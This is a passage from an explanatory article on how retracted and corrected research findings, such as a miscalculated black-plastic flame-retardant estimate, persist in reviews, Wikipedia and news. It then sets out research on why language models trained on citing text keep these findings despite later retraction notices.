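Meta-analyses give better evidence, because a researcher can take out the retracted trial and see whether the result changes. Xu and colleagues did this on a large scale in their VITALITY project. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched 82,398 citations of them for systematic reviews that had pooled their data. Just under a quarter of the trials (312) appeared in a total of 4,095 meta-analyses from 847 reviews, and 38.3% of these reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials.

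The team could reproduce the original results of 3,902 meta-analyses, and recalculated each one without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. At least one of the two changed in 20.6%, and both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages account for the many meta-analyses that share a trial or come from the same review. Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable, and in 5% of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial was retracted.

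These figures measure how much a result depends on the retracted trials. They don't show that the trials had pushed it in the wrong direction, since removing any trial leaves less data and can make a significant result nonsignificant. Xu and colleagues found nearly the same rates whether or not the retraction involved a problem with the data. The direction changed in 8.5% of meta-analyses that included a trial with such a problem and in 8.0% of the others.

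They then looked for guidelines that had used the reviews containing the 218 meta-analyses whose implied conclusion changed most. They found 157 guidelines, consensus statements and similar documents that had used these 68 reviews, though not all of them necessarily used the affected result. For example, the 2006 nausea review also compared droperidol with granisetron, another antiemetic. Removing the retracted trials left 3 of the 19 trials and eliminated a significant difference, but the 2014 guideline did not use that comparison.

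In another case the connection is closer. A 2014 review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene. A 2019 guideline used it to support Level 1A advice against using drugs of letrozole's type on their own for unexplained infertility, because they had no benefit over clomiphene. One of the review's four trials that counted dominant follicles has since been retracted. Removing it changes the difference between the drugs from −0.40 follicles (95% confidence interval −1.68 to 0.89) to 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23), which is small but statistically significant and in the other direction. The advice may still be right, since such a small difference in follicles doesn't establish a difference in pregnancy rates. But a reader who sees only the recommendation and its grade has no reason to look for a retracted trial.

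Correcting the reviews would help anyone who traced a guideline back to them, but such corrections are rare. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it should be easier to fix than a journal article. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on English-language Wikipedia. In 28.4% of cases, the Wikipedia article mentioned the retraction from the start. Editors had added 608 of the other 845 citations before the retraction and 237 afterwards, without a warning in the text.

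By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a visible warning to 103. The remaining 278, or 32.9%, were uncorrected. The median time to a correction was 1,344 days, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Corrections came at 2.3 times the rate once RetractionBot, an automated account, had flagged the citation. The bot puts its warning in the reference list, which Shi and colleagues do not count as a correction, so some of the 278 carry a warning there.

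By far the most common correction is to remove the citation, but this may leave the claim on the page. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as removed when the paper's title and DOI no longer appeared on the page. That would include cases where an editor deleted the reference but left the sentence, which removes the only link between the claim and the retraction. They don't report how often this happened. A visible warning is much safer for anyone who later reads or copies the page. The study also leaves out pages whose editors took the finding from a review, because it covers only pages that cite a retracted paper directly.

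### Claims that don't depend on the retracted paper

A lost source does harm only if the later text still contains the finding and the finding has little other support. Most papers that cite a retracted paper indirectly probably don't repeat its finding. The highly cited review in the Narayan network is mainly about molecules that dying cells release, so most papers that cite it have no reason to mention SIRT2. When a chain of six citations connects a retracted paper to 42% of a large dataset, the chain is almost no evidence that a given paper relies on the retracted one.

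The finding may also have other support. Nearly four-fifths of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated kept both their direction and significance without the retracted trials. Van der Vet and Nijveen mention two later papers suggesting that Narayan and colleagues may have been right about SIRT2. Both papers come from the same group, so they aren't independent of each other, but none of their authors worked on the original paper or the failed replication. If the finding holds up, a model that asserts it will be correct, even if it learned the finding from papers that relied on a retracted source.

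Readers can easily overestimate how much independent support a claim has once its references are gone. In both of Puy and colleagues' networks, about 30% of the documents were endpoints, which cite nothing further for the figure and so look like separate sources for it. Only about 1.5% of those endpoints contained supporting data. Likewise, ten web pages that state a medical finding without a reference may rest on ten trials or on a single retracted one.

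## Why corrections travel even less well than retractions

A retraction covers a whole paper, so anyone who hears of it knows to doubt everything in the paper. But to repeat a finding from a corrected paper safely, an author has to know both that the correction exists and whether it affects that finding.

### How journals publish corrections

A correction notice is a short article that describes the error. According to AIP Publishing, a publisher of physics journals, the notice has its own DOI, and it and the original article link to each other. Its title is often just "Corrigendum to" followed by the original title, with no description of the error. The original article normally keeps its title and DOI, without the conspicuous label that ICMJE prescribes for retracted articles.

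Some journals also amend the article itself. Farrah and Rabb (2019), in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, looked for corrections to 127 articles that reviewers had used to assess new drugs, and found that 24 had at least one. Publishers had fixed the online text of 14. Nine still contained the error, though their web pages linked to the correction notice, and Farrah and Rabb couldn't tell whether the last one had been fixed. Amending the article helps new readers, but it creates two versions with the same title and DOI, so a reference list won't show which one the citing author read.

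When an author's name is misspelt, the PubMed record shows both spellings and readers can search for either, but the National Library of Medicine only links the correction notice to the record if the error is in the text, graphs or tables.

In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and republished the report of PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, because the researchers had not properly randomised some participants. The replacement reported nearly the same reduction in cardiovascular disease, in more cautious language. A model whose training data included the retraction but not the replacement might wrongly drop the finding.

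A preprint, the version of a paper that authors post online before peer review, usually has its own DOI and sits on a server that the journal doesn't control. If a reviewer's comment or a later correction changes a number in the journal version, the preprint keeps the old number unless the authors post a new version. There seems to be little data on how often they do.

### Black plastic and a missing zero

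In September 2024, the journal *Chemosphere* published *From e-waste to living space*, a study of whether recyclers were turning old electronics, which often contain flame retardants, into household products that don't need them. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) screened 203 black plastic household products sold in the United States for bromine, an element in many flame retardants, and analysed the 20 most likely to be contaminated. Seventeen contained flame retardants.

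They also estimated how much of one banned flame retardant, BDE-209, a person would take in by cooking with a contaminated utensil. Their answer was 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For an adult weighing 60 kg, that is:

7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms per day

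They wrote 42,000. The estimated intake therefore looked like 83% of the reference dose when it was really about 8%.

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, fixed the multiplication that December. They had written that the intake "would approach" the reference dose, and now wrote that it "remains an order of magnitude lower". They did not change the intake itself. In July 2025 they published another notice that did. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, explain that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study of utensils in hot oil. They recalculated the intake from the median concentration in four contaminated utensils (250,000 nanograms per gram), the share of BDE-209 that passes into the oil (11.7%) and a constant of 0.27 in the formula:

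0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 ≈ 7,900 nanograms per day

| | September 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated intake (ng/day) | 34,700 | 34,700 | 7,900 |
| Reference dose, 60 kg adult (ng/day) | 42,000 | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Intake as a share of the reference dose | 83% | 8.3% | 1.9% |

Liu and Schreder work for the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future. The group's *Update study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025) maintains that the study's conclusions still hold: some black plastic products contain high levels of toxic flame retardants, the likely source is recycled electronics, and regulation should be stricter. It also points out that the comparison with the reference dose did not appear in the paper's highlights, abstract or conclusion.

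That is a fair defence of the December correction, but the July correction changed a number in the abstract, where Liu and colleagues had written that an intake of 34,700 nanograms exceeded estimates for intake from dust and diet. They don't say in the July notice whether 7,900 nanograms does too. Many readers also wanted to know whether their spatula was dangerous, and the evidence on that question changed a great deal. Liu and colleagues reply that they never set out to answer that question, and that a reference dose does not divide acceptable from unacceptable exposure.

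Mark Jones, an industrial chemist who campaigned for a retraction, thinks even the corrected figure is far too high. In MJPhD's *A Failed Quest*, Jones argues that the original 34,700 was the mean for all 20 analysed products, including toys and hair accessories, rather than the median for kitchen utensils. The arithmetic supports this, since the formula converts the mean concentration Jones gives, 1,095,000 nanograms per gram, to about 34,600. Jones says the authors insist that they reported the kitchen median.

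Jones's other main objection is that the samples came from the utensils' grips, which don't normally touch hot oil. Liu and colleagues confirm that they used grips and acknowledge that these may or may not touch oil. The formula is based on an experiment in which, according to McGill University, bits of black plastic were immersed in olive oil at 160 °C for 15 minutes, so it doesn't apply to the grips if they stay out of the pan.

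### What the press did with it

CNN covered the study on 1 October 2024, more than ten weeks before the first correction. *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024) quotes CNN's headline, which linked black plastic to banned flame retardants. That link is still true. *The Atlantic* told readers to throw out their black plastic spatulas, and the case for that advice depends much more on the dose than the claim in CNN's headline does.

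Some outlets updated their stories. Food Packaging Forum's *Black kitchen utensils contain banned flame retardants, study finds* quotes and cites the December corrigendum. But in November 2025, four months after the July correction, the National Center for Health Research's *High Levels of Toxic Flame Retardants Found in Toys, Kitchen Utensils* still gave the 34,700 figure.

Even articles about the correction can mislead. Popular Science's *Recent panic over black plastic started with a math error* reported that the researchers had overestimated people's exposure by as much as 12 times. The December correction raised the reference dose tenfold and left the exposure estimate unchanged. The 12 probably comes from dividing the corrected reference dose by the estimated intake (420,000 ÷ 34,700 = 12.1), which gives the margin of safety, not the size of the error.

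Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* explained the December correction accurately and added that the intake estimate was still correct. No error in the estimate had been announced at that point, but the next correction, in July 2025, withdrew it. A model that learned from the article would therefore learn the withdrawn number.

*Chemosphere* has not retracted the paper. In March 2026, the record at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where Brandsma works, listed both corrigenda below an abstract that still gave 34,700. *Ethical Implications of Being Wrong* (Jones, 2026) reports that the authors were standing by their conclusions that August. Clarivate removed *Chemosphere* from Web of Science in December 2024, but that decision was about the whole journal (Retraction Watch, *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction*).

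### How often corrections change a result

Corrections are much more common than retractions, though estimates vary with the kind of paper. Farrah and Rabb found 24 corrected articles, 19% of their sample of drug trials. Earlier studies of whole medical journals found that 2% to 4% of articles had been corrected. Farrah and Rabb suggest that drug trials are corrected more often because they tend to appear in prominent journals and have many authors.

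Most corrections do not change the main result. Farrah and Rabb counted 38 errors in the notices they studied and judged that six affected a study's conclusions, 20 affected some result but not the conclusions, and 12 were trivial. In a smaller set of 19 notices about COVID-19 treatments, *Does haste make waste?* (2023) classed only one error as serious. In that case, an abstract read "There was severe adverse event recorded in the study group", apparently because someone had left out the word "no".

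Figures about corrections are easy to misreport. *Keep calm and carry on* cites a study by Hauptman and colleagues as showing that 24% of articles in leading journals contained a significant error. But according to Farrah and Rabb, that study found published corrections for only 4% of articles. The 24% must be a share of the corrected articles or their errors, which would mean that about 1% of all articles had a published correction for a significant error.

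*Correction notices in psychology* (Heyman and Maerten, 2020) examines 214 notices from three journals. Sixty-five of them, or 30%, changed some of the results. Only three of these 65 stated that the conclusion about the main findings had changed. Another 33 stated that it still held, and 29 didn't address the question.

Authors have a reason to say their conclusions still hold, so Heyman and Maerten also compared the old and new results themselves. Of 476 corrected results that bore on a paper's main findings, they judged that 151 weakened the original conclusion and 73 strengthened it. They couldn't tell for the rest. These judgements are uncertain, since the two coders initially agreed completely on only 38% of the results. Still, an author's statement that the conclusions are unaffected is weak evidence about any particular number in the paper.

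Corrections usually appear faster than retractions. Half of those in Farrah and Rabb's sample appeared within 123 days of the article, and the median for major errors was 237 days, whereas a retraction typically takes 2.4 years. A correction is therefore more likely than a retraction to predate a model's training cutoff. The greater problem is that so few people see it.

### Whether citing authors mention corrections

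The evidence on corrections is thin. Hsiao and Schneider counted acknowledged retractions, but nobody seems to have done the same for corrections. Farrah and Rabb mention one earlier study in which other publications kept repeating major errors after they were corrected, but less often. That suggests the correction notices had some effect, although citations of most papers decline with age anyway.

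*Keep calm and carry on* quotes a survey of oncologists that helps to explain why errors persist. A third of the respondents did not read errata, and 45% had cited an article after reading only its abstract. Even a diligent author could overlook a correction, because six of the 26 notices in Farrah and Rabb's study were missing from all four databases they searched.

Counting mentions is harder for corrections than for retractions, because a citing author often has no need to mention a correction. In 2026 the European Food Safety Authority's *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants* cited Liu and colleagues as evidence that kitchen utensils made from recycled plastic can contain these chemicals. Neither correction to that paper affects this finding. A fair count would include only papers that repeat the part that changed, and someone would have to read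 each citing paper to identify them.

Nobody has shown directly that corrections travel less well than retractions. Weaker labels, patchy indexing and readers' habits make it a reasonable inference, and probably a correct one, but a large study of citing papers could overturn it.

### What a flag on the whole paper leaves out

If a database marked the *Chemosphere* paper as "corrected", a program checking an answer about black plastic against it would attach the same warning to the sound claim that some utensils contain banned flame retardants and to the false claim that cooking with them brings a person close to the reference dose. The warning would also have been the same in January and August 2025, even though 34,700 was the paper's current estimate in January and no longer was in August.

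The flag also would not help with a misleading claim that no correction addresses. According to the press release, which Jones quotes, 85% of analysed products contained toxic flame retardants. That is true of the 20 products that Liu and colleagues chose for closer analysis, of which 17 contained them, but those 17 are about 8% of the 203 products screened.

A developer could remove retracted papers from a training corpus and lose little of value, but removing corrected papers would discard a lot of sound science, since 149 of Heyman and Maerten's 214 notices changed no results. Keeping the corrected papers also keeps their wrong numbers in the corpus. To reflect the correction to the kitchen utensils paper, a model would have to keep most of what it learned from the paper, replace two figures and drop the comparison based on them. Training on the correction notices does not guarantee that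 it will.

A program that reads the notice could do better than one that only checks for a flag, if the notice is clear. The December corrigendum is a good example because it gives the old and new wording side by side. Farrah and Rabb recommend this for all corrections, along with titles that describe the error. They also want databases to put the notice's text in the abstract field, where a search would find it.

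*Amending the literature through version control* (2023) proposes a more thorough solution, borrowed from software. Each paper would link to a page where its authors list every change, and a version number would distinguish a correction from an additional analysis. A program could then compare two versions line by line. The system would depend on authors to record their own mistakes, and it would not help when a news story or review repeats a figure without saying which version it came from.

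## How training on citing text fixes a finding in the model

When a model trains on a passage that states a finding, the probability it gives to that finding rises a little, then drifts back down until the finding appears again. How much of the increase remains at the end of training depends largely on how often the finding appeared. The model is therefore much more likely to retain a retracted finding that hundreds of papers repeat than a retraction notice that appears in the corpus once or twice.

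### How a fact builds up and fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this rise and fall step by step. A step is one update of the weights, in this case after a batch of 2,048 text sequences. The team used OLMo, a series of models whose developer publishes the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They resumed OLMo's ordinary pretraining and added passages that GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the model could not have seen the facts before. They repeated some passages word for word ten times, 100 steps apart, used a new paraphrase each time for others, and showed some only once.

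After each step they measured the log probability of the words that correctly completed a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some combined facts from several of its sentences. On all three kinds the log probability jumped after the model trained on the passage and then declined. If R(t) is the share of the gain that is left t steps after the peak, the decline roughly follows

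R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where a larger *a* means faster forgetting. The model loses the same share of the gain each time the number of steps doubles, so forgetting is quick at first and then slows, but R does eventually reach zero. If the next exposure comes before then, the new gain adds to what is left of the old one, and after enough repetitions the model can produce the fact when asked. If exposures are further apart than that, the gains never accumulate, however long the training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this limit the *learnability threshold* and suggest that it explains why models are poor at rare facts.

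Word-for-word repetition produced bigger jumps than paraphrase but also faster forgetting, and the two reached similar levels by step 2,000. Paraphrasing also nearly closed the gap between the model's results on original and reworded test sentences. Citing authors mostly put a finding in their own words, so training on a few hundred papers that cite a retracted finding is closer to the paraphrase condition and should leave a model able to state the finding however someone phrases the question.

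In real training the repetitions are much further apart. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, in steps of about 4 million tokens for the smaller of its two models. If that corpus contained each of the 529 papers that cite the retracted TIGIT study once, evenly spread, the model would train on one of them about every 2,800 steps. The three or so that probably mention the retraction would come about 490,000 steps apart. The model is therefore more likely to retain the finding than the retraction. Nobody has measured whether 2,800 steps is a short enough interval for it to retain a finding like this one, and Chang and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between facts.

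### Counting documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied real facts instead of invented ones. They asked an OLMo model for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in twelve languages. They measured each fact's frequency by counting the documents in Dolma, the model's training corpus, that contained both the subject and the answer ("France" and "Paris"). After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. It was already strong after 30,000 steps.

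That figure overstates how well frequency predicts whether the model will recall any single fact. The team also tried to predict recall of each fact from its document count alone. For English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and 82% of the predictions were right. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The 18% of wrong predictions come to about 215 facts. Only seven of those were rare facts that the model recalled. The remaining facts, roughly 200, appeared in 108 or more documents, and the model still got them wrong.

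Frequent facts might also be easier for models to learn for some other reason, so *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of changing the training data. The team identified facts that OLMo 2 models first learned during a particular stretch of training. They replaced the documents in that stretch that contained both a fact's subject and its answer, then reran that stretch with the altered data. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17% to 44% of the data. When they moved documents containing both into an earlier stretch, the model improved on the facts sooner.

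A similar test used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with keyword search to find the relevant documents. Replacing those documents cut the smaller model's accuracy on questions it had just learned from 90% to 48%, and the larger model's from 81% to 51%. Guessing would give about 25%. So repetition causes learning, but a model also learns part of a fact from documents that don't state it outright. A developer who removed a retracted paper and every paper that cites it from the training data might still not remove the finding from the model.

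Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia after labelling every mention of a person, place or thing, including pronouns. Their largest model recalled frequent facts better overall, but during training it also forgot 5.2% of the most frequent facts and learned 8% of the rarest. It was more likely to get frequent facts right if the passages named both the subject and the answer than if they used phrases like "the team". Citing sentences usually name the treatment and its effect, but often identify the paper only by a number in brackets. The finding should therefore be easier to learn than which paper reported it, and it is the paper that a journal later retracts.

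Counting documents also doesn't distinguish reports of a finding from reports of its retraction. A news report that *Chest* had retracted its trial of omega-3 fats for lung disease would contain both "omega-3" and "lung disease", so it would count as a mention of the finding. Someone has to read the passages to compare how often the finding and its retraction appear.

### What scientific text enters a corpus

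Developers get much of their scientific text from ready-made collections of papers. *Dolma* (2024) describes one called peS2o, which has about 40 million open-access papers already cleaned for training. Dolma's developers used it unchanged. Such a collection stops at a fixed date. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, uses a version of peS2o that covers papers from 1 January 1970 to 6 October 2024. For the TIGIT study, this version would have nine years of papers from before the retraction in July 2024 and about three months of papers from after it. Authors would have submitted most of these later papers before the notice appeared.

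For many papers, a collection has only the abstract. The papers in peS2o come from S2ORC, a larger research corpus. According to *S2ORC* (2019), the corpus then covered 81.1 million papers but had full text from only 8.1 million PDFs and 1.5 million LaTeX source files, at most 12% of the total. An abstract states the main result, often without the limits given in the discussion section. S2ORC's abstracts come from hundreds of sources, and a copy saved before a retraction has no retraction label.

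Web crawls also collect the finding from sources such as publishers' pages, press releases, news stories, health advice and PDFs on authors' websites. News stories are especially likely to predate a correction, because reporters write about a study when it comes out, as they did with the black plastic study. Corpora include only some of this coverage, though. Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use, removed *New York Times* articles from its recent releases because of copyright concerns.

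The date of a crawl can also be misleading about the age of its text. One science-heavy crawl for *Olmo 3* ran from 12 September 2024 to 3 June 2025, but a file downloaded then may be a PDF that an author put online in 2012 and never replaced.

### Old copies in new data

Most of the text in a corpus can be much older than the training cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting the pages as they stood in mid-2019.

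Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old copies because other sites reproduce Wikipedia pages and don't update them. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses pages that differ in small ways, such as spacing or the numbering of citations. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but its data still contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

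When a Wikipedia editor adds a warning to a page that mentions a retracted paper, copies of that page on other sites presumably stay unchanged. A model with a training cutoff several years after the retraction may then train on one corrected page and a dozen uncorrected copies.

Developers can counteract this. Models trained on the Pile, an earlier public corpus, matched the date of its Wikipedia copy (March 2020) because the Pile's makers included that copy three times. After a developer removed the duplicates, the best match moved to an earlier date.

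The problem persists in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models, whose training data runs to about 2023, on 18 facts that change regularly. The models often gave an answer that had been right in an earlier year.

### Medical reviews that changed their answer

Nobody seems to have counted how often a training corpus repeats each of a large set of retracted findings and compared the counts with a model's answers. The closest study is *Facts Fade Fast*, on medical reviews whose conclusions changed. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of Cochrane's systematic reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They had GPT-4o mini turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into an answer of supported, refuted or not enough information, which produced 16,501 questions. A physician and a biomedical engineer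 checked 100 of them and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the answers correct.

Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. The data contained 1,535 questions whose reviews had more than one version, and the answer had changed for 512 of them. Two annotators checked all 512 by hand. One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the review called for better trials, and in 2019 it concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

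Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the questions without giving them any documents. The table shows how often each model gave the outdated answer to the 512 questions whose answers had changed. It also shows each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three answers. They calculated F1 twice, first treating the outdated answers as correct and then the latest ones.

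| Model | Outdated answer given | F1, outdated answers | F1, latest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

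Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. The percentages are weak evidence for this because each question had only three possible answers. A model guessing at random would pick the outdated answer a third of the time, and with 512 questions its score would usually fall between about 29% and 37%. Only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral are clearly above that range.

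A model's tendency to favor one answer could also change its score, even if it hadn't memorized any old reviews. The outdated answer was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave that answer would match the outdated answer 46% of the time. A model that always answered "supported" would match the outdated answer 30% of the time and the latest answer 43% of the time.

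The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong answer. The models often cited reviews that were many years old. On the full set of questions, the average F1 of five models was also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' cutoffs were all in 2023, so they can explain the drop only for the last year or two, but questions from recent reviews may also be harder.

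To explain the results, Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, which they describe as OLMo 2's training corpus. The name of Cochrane's journal appears in it 144,493 times. When they searched for the title of every review in their dataset, the average number of matches fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They hypothesize that models learn older conclusions more strongly because those conclusions have had longer to spread through the web and later studies. They also mention other possible causes, including distorted online reports of research and how much weight developers give to recent text.

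The hypothesis fits the results of OLMo experiments on repetition, but the title counts don't test it directly. A title in a reference list counts as a match even if the text doesn't state the review's conclusion. Cochrane also often keeps the same title when it updates a review, and a title search then can't tell the versions apart. OLMo 2, the only model whose data could be searched, also gave the fewest outdated answers. A direct test would count the passages stating the old and new conclusions for each of the 512 questions and check whether models gave the more common one.

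Superseded reviews are also only an analogy for retracted papers. When Cochrane updates a review, it publishes a full new article with its own conclusion, which other authors then cite and journalists may report. A retraction notice seldom gets such attention and usually offers no new answer to replace the old one. So a retracted finding may well persist more strongly than an outdated conclusion, but this study can't show whether it does.

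### Counting passages for one finding

Most of the text about a retracted finding can omit the retraction. Suppose a journal published a trial of a new drug in 2015 and retracted it in 2021, and a developer assembled a corpus in 2024. The corpus contains 50 papers that cite the trial, and three of them mention the retraction. These numbers are invented, but three in 50 is close to the average rate for citing papers.

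| Text in the corpus | Asserts the finding | Reports the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the paper or its abstract | 12 | 3 |
| Papers citing it before the retraction | 150 | 0 |
| Papers citing it afterwards | 47 | 3 |
| Guidelines, textbooks and web pages that rely on those papers | 60 | 0 |
| News stories | 20 | 1 |
| The retraction notice and copies of it | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **289** | **11** |

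In the training data, texts that state the finding outnumber those that note its retraction by about 26 to 1. If every author who cited the trial after 2021 had mentioned the retraction, the ratio would still be 242 to 58, or about 4 to 1. If the developer instead deleted all 15 copies of the paper, the ratio would rise to about 35 to 1, because three of those copies carried the retraction label.

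An experiment with much simpler data suggests how such a ratio affects a model. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule and made up half of the data, the models generally showed no preference for the right ones. When wrong solutions made up 60% of the data, the model favoured them in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it favoured them in 90% of pairs.

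Random errors did less well than consistent ones. In a model with 86 million parameters, the right solution received 59% of the probability even though it made up only half of the data. An inherited claim is more like a consistent error, since hundreds of authors repeat the same result from the same trial. The comparison is loose, because a retraction notice doesn't supply a rival solution and these models are tiny, but it suggests that training won't filter out a finding just because it is false.

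The passage count doesn't account for when each passage appears in training. Because gains fade as training continues, a passage near the end may matter more than the same passage near the start. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. Eleven passages about a retraction could therefore have a larger effect if several came late.

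It also treats every passage as equal, although developers do not. After the main pretraining run, *Olmo 3* goes through a second stage on 100 billion tokens of the developers' highest-quality pretraining data and practice material for tasks such as mathematics and answering questions. Passages they select for this stage get extra exposure late in training. Whether this reinforces the finding or the retraction depends on which documents they select. They might easily include a well-written review that cites the trial and leave out a two-sentence retraction notice.

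The count also cannot show which of two things a model has learned will appear in its answer. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models on changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state. For 4% to 10% of the facts where a model could produce the newer name, it favoured the old name by default but the new one when the question included a date. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour the older names because those appear more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly.

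Post-training, in which developers train the pretrained model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, changes the result again. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examined when models answer from memory even though the prompt gives a different answer. Models do this more often for frequent facts, but post-training makes it more common in some model families and less common in others. Post-training can also change how a model presents a finding. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to write that "studies have shown" an effect without naming any study, which they attributed to preference training.

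## Why a later notice does not overwrite the claim

A model can learn that a journal retracted a paper and still repeat the paper's finding. The retraction notice only links the paper's title to its retracted status. To stop repeating the finding, the model has to change its answers to every question about it, including those that mention neither the paper nor its authors.

### A paper's status and its finding

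*Chest* retracted an omega-3 trial in 2008. Training on the retraction notice makes the word "retracted" more probable after the trial's title, but someone with COPD is more likely to ask whether fish oil improves fitness than to type the title. For the notice to affect the answer, the model has to connect the question to the finding, the finding to the trial, and the trial to its retraction. The link from finding to trial is probably the weakest, since citing sentences seldom name the trial.

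Models don't make such connections readily. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked each model to reply as Pangolin, using a prompt that didn't mention German. Accuracy was about zero when the training data repeated each description in the same words. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the models could do the task, and larger models did it better. When the prompt instead named the company behind Pangolin, the models had to combine two facts and succeeded only partly.

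A retraction notice resembles the condition that failed because it is usually one short text that databases copy unchanged. These models are old, though, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A current model that reasons before answering could recall the trial, then its status, and revise its answer, but it would still need to recall the trial first.

### What an update leaves behind

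Even training a model on a new version of the claim itself may not displace the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts in fields such as medicine and politics, so that no model could have learned them before. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and fine-tuned (further trained) models on them, using two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Once a model had learned a fact, they replaced the answer in every paraphrase and continued training.

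Davidson and colleagues tested generation with open questions ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and verification with yes-or-no questions ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). After the update, the models generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they said yes to both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They attribute it to the new training data, which contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and they expect most real updates to lack such a statement too.

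After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate a learned answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined slowly and then levelled off. A model that no longer produces a retracted finding may therefore still confirm it when a user asks whether it is true. Researchers who asked only open questions would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the finding.

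The experiment added short, clear sentences to finished models, so pretraining may work differently. Davidson and colleagues also looked for the pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 by asking whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks than with songs from later ones. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with both, which looks more like confusion about dates than an old fact surviving its replacement.

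### A retraction supplies no new answer

The old answer disappeared from generation in this experiment at least partly because another answer took its place. For any question q, a model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to 1:

p(old | q) + p(new | q) + p(any other | q) = 1

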